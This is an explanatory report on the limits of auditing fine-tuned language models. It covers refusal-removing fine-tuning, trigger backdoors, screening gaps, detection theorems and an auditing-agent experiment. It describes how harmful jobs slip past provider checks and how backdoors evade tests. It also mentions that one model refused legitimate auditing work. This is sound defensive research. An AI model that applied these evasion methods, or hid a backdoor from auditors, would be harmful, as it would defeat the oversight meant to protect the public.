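# The limits of auditing fine-tuning jobs, weights and interaction logs as a safeguard against misuse of language models

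## What an audit of a fine-tuned model can inspect

A language model computes its text from a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples or rewards. Businesses use it to give a general model the tone of their support desk or the vocabulary of their trade. The same procedure can turn a model that refuses to help with fraud or weapons into one that complies, and auditors try to find out whether this has happened. The auditor may be the company that runs the tuning service, a regulator, or someone who has downloaded the model.

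An audit of a fine-tuned model can cover the training data, the settings of the training run, the weights, and the interaction logs, which record what users sent to the model, what it answered and which account was used. Few auditors have access to all four.

### How fine-tuning changes a model

A fine-tuning job is one training run that a customer requests. It starts from a base model and produces a new set of weights. The auditor examines the resulting model, called the suspect model. The weight difference is the suspect model's weights minus the base model's weights.

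In supervised fine-tuning, the commonest kind, the customer supplies prompts together with the answers that the model ought to give. Training then looks for the change in the weights, Δθ, that minimises

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ denotes the base model's weights. In example i, sᵢ is the standing instruction to the model, uᵢ is the user's message, aᵢ is the desired answer, and p is the probability that the model gives to that answer. The term −log p is large when the answer is improbable, so the answers that the base model was least likely to produce affect training most. The formula treats a polite customer-service reply and instructions for a crime the same way. A refusal is an answer with a high probability, and training can lower that probability as it can for any other answer.

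Microsoft offers its customers two further methods. Direct preference optimization uses pairs of answers and shifts the model towards the better one in each pair. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model produces its own answers, so the training data need not contain any. A grader scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The grader defines what the training rewards, so an auditor has to read it as well as the prompts.

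Training may alter every weight in the model, or it may leave the original weights fixed and add an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The usual technique for adapters is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A block of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA adapter of rank 8 represents the change to that block as the product of two thin matrices, which together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. Microsoft's hosted jobs use LoRA for reasons of speed and cost, according to the company's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*. The adapter is convenient for an auditor in one respect, because it isolates everything that the job changed.

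The simplest way to make a model dangerous is to remove its refusals. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes models that were trained on a few harmful examples and then also complied with kinds of harmful requests that were absent from the training data. The brief attributes this to fine-tuning stripping away guardrails and exposing behaviour that was already there. Fine-tuning can also add a harmful skill that the base model lacked, but the customer then has to supply the knowledge, which leaves more for an auditor to find in the data. Or it can install a backdoor, a trained behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input, called the trigger, so a tester who doesn't have the trigger sees an ordinary model.

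### The experiments of 2023 and what followed

Modern concern about tuning services goes back to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two models. One was GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that they could reach only through OpenAI's tuning service. The other was Llama-2-7b-Chat, a Meta model with open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter. The researchers then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories drawn from OpenAI's and Meta's lists of prohibited uses. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5.

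| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 explicitly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 explicitly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples with no overtly harmful text (highest result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a harmless instruction set | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, a harmless instruction set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

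The starting values differ because each dataset had its own system prompt. The ten-example job on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents, and as far as the researchers knew, none of their jobs triggered the checks OpenAI ran on training data at the time.

The 2023 results on removing refusals contradict Microsoft's advice to customers. OpenAI and Microsoft both require at least ten examples for a fine-tuning job, and Microsoft says that so few will not noticeably influence the model's responses. That may well be true for teaching a model a new task.

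The last two rows matter for auditing despite their smaller numbers. Alpaca and Dolly are collections of everyday instructions and answers, and Qi and colleagues made only one pass through each. They suggest that safety declined because the model forgets part of its safety training as it learns something else, or because training for helpfulness conflicts with training for harmlessness. The damage was uneven, with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently among the weaker categories. It also grew with larger learning rates and smaller batches, which are job settings and don't appear in the training data. So a customer with an innocent dataset can end up with a less safe model. An auditor looking for bad intent and one looking for a less safe model will disagree about that customer, and many disputes over false alarms are about which of the two the audit was meant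 to find.

The same study gives an early example of how testing a finished model can miss a backdoor. The researchers built a backdoored version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its harmfulness rate on the 330 instructions was 4.2% without the trigger, not far from the untouched model's 1.8%, but 63.3% with it.

The weakness found in GPT-3.5 Turbo persisted in later models. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes eight harmful models fine-tuned from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, using methods from the research literature. All eight got past the existing defences. Some looked safe under a standard test and gave harmful answers only under targeted elicitation, which uses inputs modelled on patterns in the training data. The researchers included a method only after confirming that it worked, so the eight cases do not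 show how often an attempt succeeds.

Safety scores turned out to be less stable than the 2023 figures imply. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) covers 150 fine-tuned versions of two base models. Their safety scores varied with the content of a general-purpose dataset, with the random seed of the training run (same data, same settings) and with the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. Qi and colleagues had set the temperature to zero, which removes that source of variation, but users of a deployed model need not do so. A single pass or fail on one tuned model is therefore closer to one draw from a distribution than to a fixed property of the model.

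### Who holds the evidence

Which of the four kinds of material an auditor can examine depends on where the tuning took place.

| | Hosted tuning service | Stranger's model on a public hub | Model altered and run privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Customer and provider | Uploader, unless the uploader publishes it | Operator |
| Job settings | Customer and provider | Uploader, unless the uploader publishes them | Operator |
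| Weights | Provider | Anyone who downloads the model | Operator |
| Interaction logs | Provider, for as long as it keeps them | Whoever runs a copy, for that copy | Operator, if the operator keeps any |

In a hosted service, the customer uploads a file of examples, the provider trains the model on its own machines, and the customer can use the result but has no access to the weights. The Stanford HAI brief argues that such services bring the risk of closed models closer to that of open ones. Unlike with open models, however, the provider can see how the model was fine-tuned. Microsoft's job record, for instance, includes the number of passes through the data, the batch size, a multiplier for the learning rate and the random seed. A results file logs the model's error at each training step, and the service saves a working copy of the model after each full pass. But a customer may start a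 new job from a model that an earlier job produced, and the later job's record then covers only the last stage of training. Logs may also be kept for a limited time. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide gives 30 days as the default storage period for answers in one of its main interfaces.

A regulator or an outside researcher has none of this except by the provider's consent or by force of law.

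Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model from a public hub has all of its weights, unlike a customer of a closed service, but typically lacks its training history. A dataset published with the model may not be the one the uploader used. To compute the weight difference, the downloader must also know which base model was used and have a copy of it. Usage is spread across everyone who runs the model, so no single party has logs of more than a fraction of it.

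Someone who alters an open-weight model and runs it on private hardware holds all four kinds of material. An outsider can inspect at most whatever text from the model surfaces.

In practice, these categories overlap a little. Microsoft's hosted tuning also accepts several open-weight models, including Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Customers can tune these models through a provider that can monitor the work, or on their own. When a provider makes its checks stricter, some customers move from the first column of the table to the third.

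### What hosted services check

The providers' own documentation describes checks at three moments: before training, after training and during use.

Before training, Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, automatically checks the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer is told which categories caused the failure. Even customers with permission to loosen the filters on a deployed model cannot change these thresholds.

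OpenAI also screens training files, and the fullest outside account of this screening comes from its customer forum. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer quotes the rejection notice, which gives two possible grounds. Either too many examples in the file violate the usage policies, or the file is meant to produce outputs that do. The customer had already run every example through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged none. If the report is right, the check on training files is stricter than the public tool or examines more than one record at a time. In a second thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer who calls their data clean makes a similar complaint.

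Nobody outside OpenAI can verify such claims, but one report from a Microsoft customer shows how a legitimate training file can fail a safety check. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) describes a job that stopped because the check had counted 70 violent items. The data was for a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories, and the flagged items were essential because a classifier needs examples of violent text to learn to recognise it.

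After training, the service tests the tuned model. OpenAI assesses each model in 13 categories, which include hate, self-harm instructions, sexual content involving minors, violence, and advice on illicit acts. If the model misses the pass threshold in any category, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which category failed, so that the customer can fix the data and try again. A dishonest customer can use this feedback too. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the tuned model, looks for the same four kinds of harm as in its data check, and withholds the model if the rate of harmful answers exceeds an acceptable level. It stores only whether the model is deployable, which protects the customer's privacy but leaves no transcript of the test for later investigators.

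Neither company's guide gives the thresholds as numbers or reports how often the test errs. The thresholds or the test may also change over time. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports repeating an old job on GPT-4.1 mini with the same data, seed and settings; the first model had passed OpenAI's test, but the second failed. A reply in the thread says OpenAI had released an update to prevent a recurrence. Given the random variation that the study of 150 tuned models found, a model close to a threshold could perhaps pass or fail by chance, even if the test stayed the same.

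A more basic limitation is that both tests use only the tester's questions. The backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo of 2023 behaved nearly as well as the original on such questions, and so did several of the eight later models.

Providers monitor fine-tuned models during use. OpenAI applies the checks in its *Safety checks* guide to all fine-tuned models. Using an identifier supplied by the customer's software, it may block an individual end user for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, and it can withdraw all access from an organisation that repeatedly violates policy. Microsoft runs its hosted OpenAI models with content filters and an abuse-detection system. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, classes monitoring and access control as deployment-level measures, separate from measures that act on the model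 itself. The distinction matters here because monitoring can catch a harmful answer from a model that passed every earlier test, but only while the model stays on the provider's machines.

### Who still offers the tuning of closed models

Hosted fine-tuning, in which the provider sees everything, is becoming less common, at least for OpenAI's models. OpenAI is closing self-serve fine-tuning in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never run a job have been unable to start one. Since 2 July, the same has applied to organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models, which is due on 23 October 2026 for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. OpenAI does not cite safety as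 a reason in the notice. The software company Tessl, on its blog, attributes the change to newer models needing less tuning.

Under the retirement schedule that Microsoft had published by June 2026, existing customers can fine-tune GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini until April 2027 at the earliest and run the resulting models until October 2027. For everyone else, training ends when the base model retires, which is 1 October 2026 for GPT-4o, 14 October for the GPT-4.1 family and 16 October for o4-mini. Reinforcement fine-tuning of the newer GPT-5 was in private preview in the spring. On Microsoft's product blog, davevoutila (2026), in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, spoke of hundreds of customers and trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) for tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini alone.

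The terms at other companies are harder to establish. Egler and colleagues listed Anthropic and Google among the companies with tuning services in 2025. Tessl reported on its company blog that managed tuning remained available for Google's Gemini on Vertex AI and for Anthropic's Claude on Amazon Bedrock, but a company blog is weak evidence of what is available in October 2026.

If the contraction continues, more fine-tuning will presumably start from open-weight models. Some of that work will stay on hosted platforms, and the rest will move to machines that only the operator can inspect.

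### How to express an auditor's errors

An audit often produces a risk score, and someone must then choose the threshold above which a job counts as suspicious. The detection rate is the share of harmful jobs that the audit flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless jobs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates or leaves them unchanged.

Suppose an auditor scores nine jobs from 0 to 10. The four harmful jobs score 9, 8, 6 and 3, and the five harmless jobs score 7, 4, 2, 1 and 1. With a threshold of 5, the audit flags three of the four harmful jobs and one of the five harmless ones, for a detection rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 20%. With a threshold of 8, the detection rate falls to 50% and the false positive rate to zero.

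AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes how well the scores separate harmful from harmless cases without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect separation. The nine jobs form 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one harmful and one harmless job. The harmful job scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85.

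An auditor with a good AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold a provider would use. Egler and colleagues gave different sets of tools to an auditing agent, a language model that investigates a suspect model and reports a risk score. The set with the highest AUROC, 0.865, gave a detection rate of 47.7% at a false positive rate of 1%. The full set had a lower AUROC, 0.811, but a higher detection rate, 56.2%, at the same false positive rate. The 1% is a rough figure because it amounts to one false alarm in 100 audits, which covered only five different harmless models.

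Even a 1% false positive rate is a burden when harmful jobs are rare. If ten of 10,000 jobs were harmful, an auditor with the better of those two results would flag five or six of the ten, along with about 100 harmless jobs, so roughly one flag in nineteen would be right.

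## What mathematics says about detectability

An auditor has to tell harmful cases from harmless ones using the available material. If the two look nearly alike in that material, no method of analysis can reliably separate them. Statistics quantifies this limit. Cryptography adds a stricter one, because a real auditor has limited computing time and can miss differences that exist.

### The ceiling on any audit

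Let P₁ be the probability distribution of the auditor's material when the case is harmful, and P₀ its distribution when the case is harmless. The material could be a training file, a set of weights or a month of interaction logs. Whatever the method, the audit comes down to a set A of observations that lead to a flag. The detection rate is then P₁(A), and the false positive rate is P₀(A). The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest gap that any choice of A can produce:

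TV(P₀, P₁) = max over A of [P₁(A) − P₀(A)]

It is 0 when the two kinds of case look exactly alike and 1 when no observation could come from both. The auditor's own A is one of the candidates in that maximum, so

detection rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(P₀, P₁)

An auditor gains nothing by deciding partly at random, because the result is an average over such sets. The bound is standard in hypothesis testing. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) applies it to privacy attacks and credits it to Kairouz and colleagues (2015).

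If the total variation distance (TV) between harmful and harmless cases is 0.1, an auditor who accepts a false positive rate of 1% can detect at most 11% of harmful cases. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives an upper bound on the AUROC of 1/2 + TV − TV²/2, which is 0.595 here. A measured detection rate also sets a minimum for the distance. One auditing agent detected 56.2% of harmful jobs at a false positive rate of 1%, so the harmful and harmless cases in that study were at least 0.55 apart, sampling error aside.

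More access never lowers the ceiling, since an auditor can ignore whatever does not help. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, use this to rank backdoor detectors. In their setting the attacker replaces a share γ of the N training examples, and training then runs as usual. The weakest detector has the trained weights and some clean examples. Stronger ones have the training data itself, then exact knowledge of how clean examples are distributed, and finally exact knowledge of the poisoned examples too. Even this last detector, faced with an equal mix of clean and backdoored cases, errs with a probability of at least

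1/2 − (γN/2) · d

where d is the total variation distance between one clean and one poisoned example. If 1% of 1,000 examples are poisoned and d is 0.02, the error is at least 40%, against 50% for a guess.

The same work proves a much bleaker theorem for auditors who don't know the attack in advance, which is the situation real auditors face. Even if a detector knows the clean distribution perfectly, handling any possible attack requires a training set that grows roughly with the square root of the number of possible records, unless poisoned and clean examples can never coincide. A record of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible values, so the detector would need around 10²³⁵ examples. This is a worst case over every conceivable distribution, and Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in specific scenarios. They conclude that a detector always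 relies on some assumption about the attacker, whether or not its designer states it. They also observe that almost all published defences are evaluated only on backdoored models, with no false positive rate. The ceiling applies to the difference between the detection rate and the false positive rate, so the detection rate alone can't show how good an audit is.

### Records that look harmless one at a time

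Small differences between individual records can add up. Suppose single records from a harmful and a harmless source are a distance δ apart, and the auditor has n independent records from one of the sources. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* shows that the distance between collections of n records from the two sources is then at least 1 − 2·exp(−nδ²/2). With δ = 0.1 and a thousand records, this distance is above 0.98. A provider that judges each record separately and discards the scores loses this advantage.

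If δ is zero, adding up the evidence from single records doesn't help tell the two sources apart, even though they may still differ. For example, suppose two machines each toss a pair of fair coins, and the tosses are independent in the first machine, but in the second both coins always land the same way.

| Outcome | Independent coins | Matching coins |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/4 | 1/2 |
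| Heads, tails | 1/4 | 0 |
| Tails, heads | 1/4 | 0 |
| Tails, tails | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Suppose one machine tosses two independent fair coins and a second tosses two fair coins that always match. Each coin alone comes up heads half the time in both machines, so an observer who judges one coin at a time can't do better than guessing, even after a million tosses. For pairs, the total variation distance between the machines is 1/2. An observer who flags every matching pair catches the second machine every time and wrongly flags the first half the time. Ten pairs from the same machine are nearly conclusive, because independent coins match ten times in a row only about 0.1% of the time.

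A provider that screens a training file or a log record by record is in the position of the observer who looks at single tosses. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) found in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* that defences which try to detect individual harmful training or inference samples are fundamentally limited in their ability to prevent misuse of fine-tuning.

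Auditors can respond by examining records together, but this is harder in a real file than in the coin example because they don't know which records belong together. A file of 1,000 records contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. A test with a 1% false positive rate, run on every pair in a harmless file of that size, would produce about 5,000 false flags. An auditor who searches for joint patterns therefore needs some idea of which patterns to look for, as one would expect from Pichler and colleagues' theorem.

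### Testing a model without the trigger

An auditor can also skip the data and question the finished model. Suppose that a random test prompt sets off a backdoor with probability e, and that the auditor always recognises the bad answer. The chance that n independent prompts find the backdoor is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If a backdoor fires on one prompt in a million, a test with 330 prompts, the number of harmful instructions in the 2023 experiments, has about a 0.03% chance of finding it. A 95% chance would take about three million prompts. If all 330 answers are clean, an auditor can be 95% confident only that any backdoor fires on less than about 0.9% of prompts. A backdoor that fires on one ordinary prompt in 200 could still pass the test.

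A one-in-a-million chance of hitting the trigger may overstate the auditor's odds. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even two tokens in a fixed order allow 2.5 billion combinations. An auditor who searches for a trigger phrase by testing has to guess it, as Khilar (2026) points out in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, while the attacker already knows it.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for loan decisions. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications it held back from training. But it learns little from these checks about how the model treats applicants with rare profiles, and a dishonest firm could train the model so that a tiny change to any application secures approval.

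The formula assumes that the auditor chooses prompts without any knowledge of the trigger. If targeted elicitation raises e to one in a hundred, 330 prompts will find the backdoor about 96% of the time. An auditor who has the weights might also search for a triggering input by calculation instead of by trial. Cryptography helps answer whether such a search must succeed, given enough skill.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

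The total variation bound covers every possible test, including tests too slow to run in practice. A real auditor can run only efficient tests, which in computer science are tests whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Two kinds of model can be very far apart in total variation even though no efficient test can distinguish them. Cryptographers call such a difference computationally undetectable. In encryption, for example, the ciphertext may determine the message completely, but nobody without the key can extract it in reasonable time.

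In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that backdoors in classifiers can be undetectable. The strength of the result depends on what the auditor is allowed to inspect.

If the auditor can only submit inputs and read outputs, the result holds for any classifier. Like most of modern cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. This remains true if the auditor can also read the weights, although the auditor may then notice that the model contains something unusual.

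Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result for a narrower class of models, in which no efficient test can detect the backdoor even if auditors have the weights and the training data. These models have a single hidden layer with random weights, and ordinary training adjusts only the layer after it. For one type of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, an assumption also used in encryption designed to resist quantum computers. For another type, it assumes the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. The researchers call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive the further training that practical networks undergo.

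*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes backdoors that even an auditor with unlimited computing time can detect little better than by chance, because the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is small. The result covers networks with many layers, under three conditions. The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m, the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range. The total variation distance is then about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With n = 1,000,000 and m = 100 that would be 0.01, so no auditor's detection rate could exceed the false positive rate by more than one percentage point.

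This backdoor lets its owner take any input and produce a very different one that the model treats as almost the same. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can do this efficiently. Bogdanov and colleagues note that honestly trained models of this class also have such pairs of inputs, but no one can find them. The dishonest trainer's advantage is knowing where the pairs are, which explains how the weights can contain so little evidence of the backdoor.

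It is uncertain how much of this applies to a fine-tuned language model. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 extension of the Goldwasser results to a class of language models as far from practical, partly because even the honest models in that class must contain deliberately scrambled programs. They also report that one of the 2022 backdoors is weaker than it looks, since someone without the key can efficiently outperform someone who has it. A 2024 result by Draguns and colleagues is closer to today's language models. They placed a backdoor directly in the weights of a transformer, the usual architecture for such models, in a form that an auditor cannot trigger by searching for inputs. None of these theorems deals with a LoRA adapter produced by an ordinary fine-tuning job.

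### Where learning helps the defender

Since no efficient test is guaranteed to flag a backdoored model, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied an easier problem in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The defender receives a model and one input and must decide whether that input is the trigger. A provider monitoring a deployed model is in roughly this position, but an auditor examining a model before release has no such input.

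Their answer takes the form of a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original function f, which labels each input 0 or 1, and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*, which must give a different answer from f on the trigger but may differ from it on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and has to say which.

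With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC · ε)), where Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the class of functions that the attacker may use. It measures the flexibility of the class as the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. The defender learns from a small sample of the suspect function's own answers to predict what a normal function would output for the input in question, repeats this with fresh samples, and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the actual answer.

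A rare trigger therefore helps this defender, although it makes blind testing ineffective. When ε is tiny, the samples almost never include an input on which the backdoor acts, so the predictions reflect normal behaviour and the trigger is easy to detect. But ε must be well below 1/VC, and the VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of weights. For a model with billions of weights, the guarantee would cover only extremely rare triggers.

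Computing time also matters. Christiano and colleagues show that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defence exists for that class. For general programs of moderate size (polynomial-size circuits), they show that none exists, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs, both exist. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a chain of yes-or-no questions, have an efficient defence when inputs are uniformly random. The defender need only check whether the suspect input took an unusually long path through the tree. This doesn't require learning the tree, which hints that understanding how a model computes an answer could sometimes take less computation than learning to imitate it.

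Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives defenders a stronger result but assumes a weaker attacker, who can influence the model only through the training labels, by choosing which examples get the malicious answer. The defender wants to recover the rule that separates triggers from other inputs, because blocking known triggers one by one fails when the attacker can keep producing new ones.

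If training on m labelled examples yields a model whose backdoor fires on new triggers and not on other inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule for when to fire from those m examples. A defender with m labelled examples of their own can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for any efficient learner, training cannot install it. A secret key doesn't help an attacker who installs a backdoor this way, because the key either reaches the weights only through the same labels or sits in the input, where the defender can read it.

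Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two secret rules, one easy to learn and one hard for the usual training methods to learn. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Rule, with 10,000 trigger examples | Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Hard to learn | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

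The models did fit most of the training examples for the hard rule, with an accuracy of 0.82 to 0.87, but they had memorised these examples without finding the pattern. Three older backdoor attacks, designed to escape particular detectors, gave similar results. Averaged over the four models, attackers scored between 0.79 and 0.90 and defenders between 0.80 and 0.88.

The weak point is that the defender needs labelled triggers. Kaneko treats obtaining them as a separate problem and suggests adversarial testing or incident investigations as sources. In one experiment, an automated search of the backdoored model supplied candidate triggers instead. This worked with little or no extra effort for simple rules, but for the most complex rule most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The theorem also concerns reconstructing a backdoor's rule, not discovering that the backdoor exists, so it gives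 no way to detect a backdoor that an auditor has never seen fire.

### Whether the results conflict

Goldwasser and colleagues say that some backdoors escape every efficient test, and Kaneko says that a defender can reconstruct any backdoor installed by poisoned labels. Both can be true because the two claims concern attackers with different powers and defenders with different tasks.

| Result | What the attacker controls | What the defender has | What follows |
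|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, any classifier | The finished model | Answers to queries | No efficient test finds a difference |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, one hidden layer | The random numbers used in training | Weights and training data | No efficient test finds the backdoor |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | The random numbers in the first layer | Weights | Even unlimited computing time barely helps |
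| Christiano and colleagues | The function, but not the trigger | The function and one input | Efficient defence for learnable classes, none for general circuits |
| Kaneko | The labels of training examples | Weights and labelled triggers | The defender recovers the rule from no more examples than the attacker used |

Kaneko sorts earlier work in much this way, and Khilar makes the same distinction between attackers who construct the weights and attackers who must train on poisoned data. Goldwasser and colleagues remark in their 2022 work that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably not meet their standard of undetectability, because statistical methods for finding traces of poisoning already exist.

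A customer of a hosted tuning service resembles Kaneko's attacker, while the provider controls the weights and the random numbers. The impossibility theorems are therefore a bigger problem for a customer who distrusts the provider than for a provider who distrusts a customer. Someone who uploads a model to a public hub can set its weights to any values, and the person who downloads it has no theorem like Kaneko's to rely on.

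A hosted customer differs from Kaneko's attacker, however, in choosing the inputs in the training file as well as the answers. The proof requires those inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker later uses the backdoor, and it excludes inputs tailored to a secret. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has exploited this gap to gain cryptographic protection, but the theorem does not rule one out. The proof does extend to preference pairs made from labelled examples, so an attacker does not escape the theorem merely by using direct preference optimization.

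Obtaining labelled triggers is also easier for a provider that hosts the fine-tuning, because the customer's training file contains the examples that installed the backdoor. The provider still has to work out which examples those are.

### Intent

Suppose a security team fine-tunes a model to write fraudulent emails for testing a spam filter, and a criminal fine-tunes the same base model on the same file to defraud people. With the same settings and random numbers, the two jobs produce the same weights. If an audit is supposed to flag the criminal and pass the security team, P₀ and P₁ are identical for this pair, and their total variation distance is zero. An audit that stops 80% of criminals in this position therefore also stops 80% of security teams, no matter how much computing time it has or whether it can access the weights.

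The same ambiguity appears in the theorems. Bogdanov and colleagues observe that the hidden structure a dishonest trainer could exploit would also let an honest trainer prove ownership of a model with only two queries. Christiano and colleagues had to require that the original function be chosen before the random trigger. Otherwise, the attacker could present the removal of an old backdoor as the insertion of a new one, and the defender could not tell which function was the original.

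Interaction logs can sometimes distinguish the criminal from the security team once the criminal starts emailing victims through the provider's service, but the team's test messages may read exactly like the criminal's. If both customers copy the model's answers and use them elsewhere, the auditor's material may not show their different purposes at all. The provider would then have to learn those purposes from something else, such as who each customer is.

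## Experiments on training data and fine-tuning jobs

Theorems can set an upper limit on an auditor's success, but only experiments show how close an actual auditor comes to it. Egler and colleagues gave their auditing agent the customer's training file, the base model and the suspect model, which is about as much as a hosted provider could provide before anyone uses the suspect model. The agent audited 13 fine-tuning jobs, eight harmful and five harmless.

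The harmful jobs came from the research literature. Two weakened the model's refusals when it was given a particular standing instruction, and two taught it to converse in encoded text. One hid its harmful examples in an ordinary file, where they made up 1% of the records. Another trained the model on insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment, where a model becomes harmful in unrelated fields as well. A further job made the same behaviour appear only in response to a trigger. The last trained the model on number sequences written by a harmful model. The harmless jobs were two general instruction sets (Alpaca and HelpSteer), a protein dataset, a collection of texts in Kashmiri, and insecure code labelled as teaching material.

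Screening the files record by record did little to identify the harmful ones. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the harmful files. It flagged 10.75% of the examples in HelpSteer, the harmless dataset used to build the file with 1% harmful records, but none of the flags in that mixed file fell on a harmful record.

### How the agent works

The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, with instructions and tools but no special training. The researchers preferred it to the larger Opus 4 because Opus's safeguards made it refuse to handle encoded text or questions about weapons of mass destruction.

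The auditing agent usually starts with the training file. It can read single examples, or have a cheaper model summarise the file in blocks of 100 so that the whole file is covered. It uses the patterns it finds to form a hypothesis about what the job might teach, then puts the same questions to the base model and the suspect model and compares the answers. Egler and colleagues assume that the base model is harmless, so only differences between the two count as evidence against the job. The agent can also run the benchmark of 330 harmful instructions from the 2023 experiments, either unchanged or adapted to the hypothesis (targeted elicitation). It then gives a risk score from 0 to 10, where 0 to 2 means minimal risk and 9 or 10 means severe and systematic failure.

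In one audit of the backdoored job, the agent noticed a marker that recurred in the training examples. The suspect model gave harmful answers to 6.3% of the benchmark without the marker and 40.3% with it, and the agent scored the job 9. In the file with 1% harmful records, the agent found the suspicious examples through the summaries. The suspect model gave harmful answers to 2.3% of the unchanged benchmark and 51.0% of an adapted version. The agent also ran the adapted version on the base model, which gave 5.3% harmful answers, and this ruled out the adaptation alone as the cause.

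### What each tool added

Egler and colleagues ran the audit 20 times for every job with each set of tools, which gave 160 scores for harmful jobs and 100 for harmless ones per set of tools. The percentages below are detection rates at three false positive rates.

| Tools available to the agent | 0% | 1% | 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
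| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Data, questions, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Data, questions, targeted elicitation | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| Data, questions, summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
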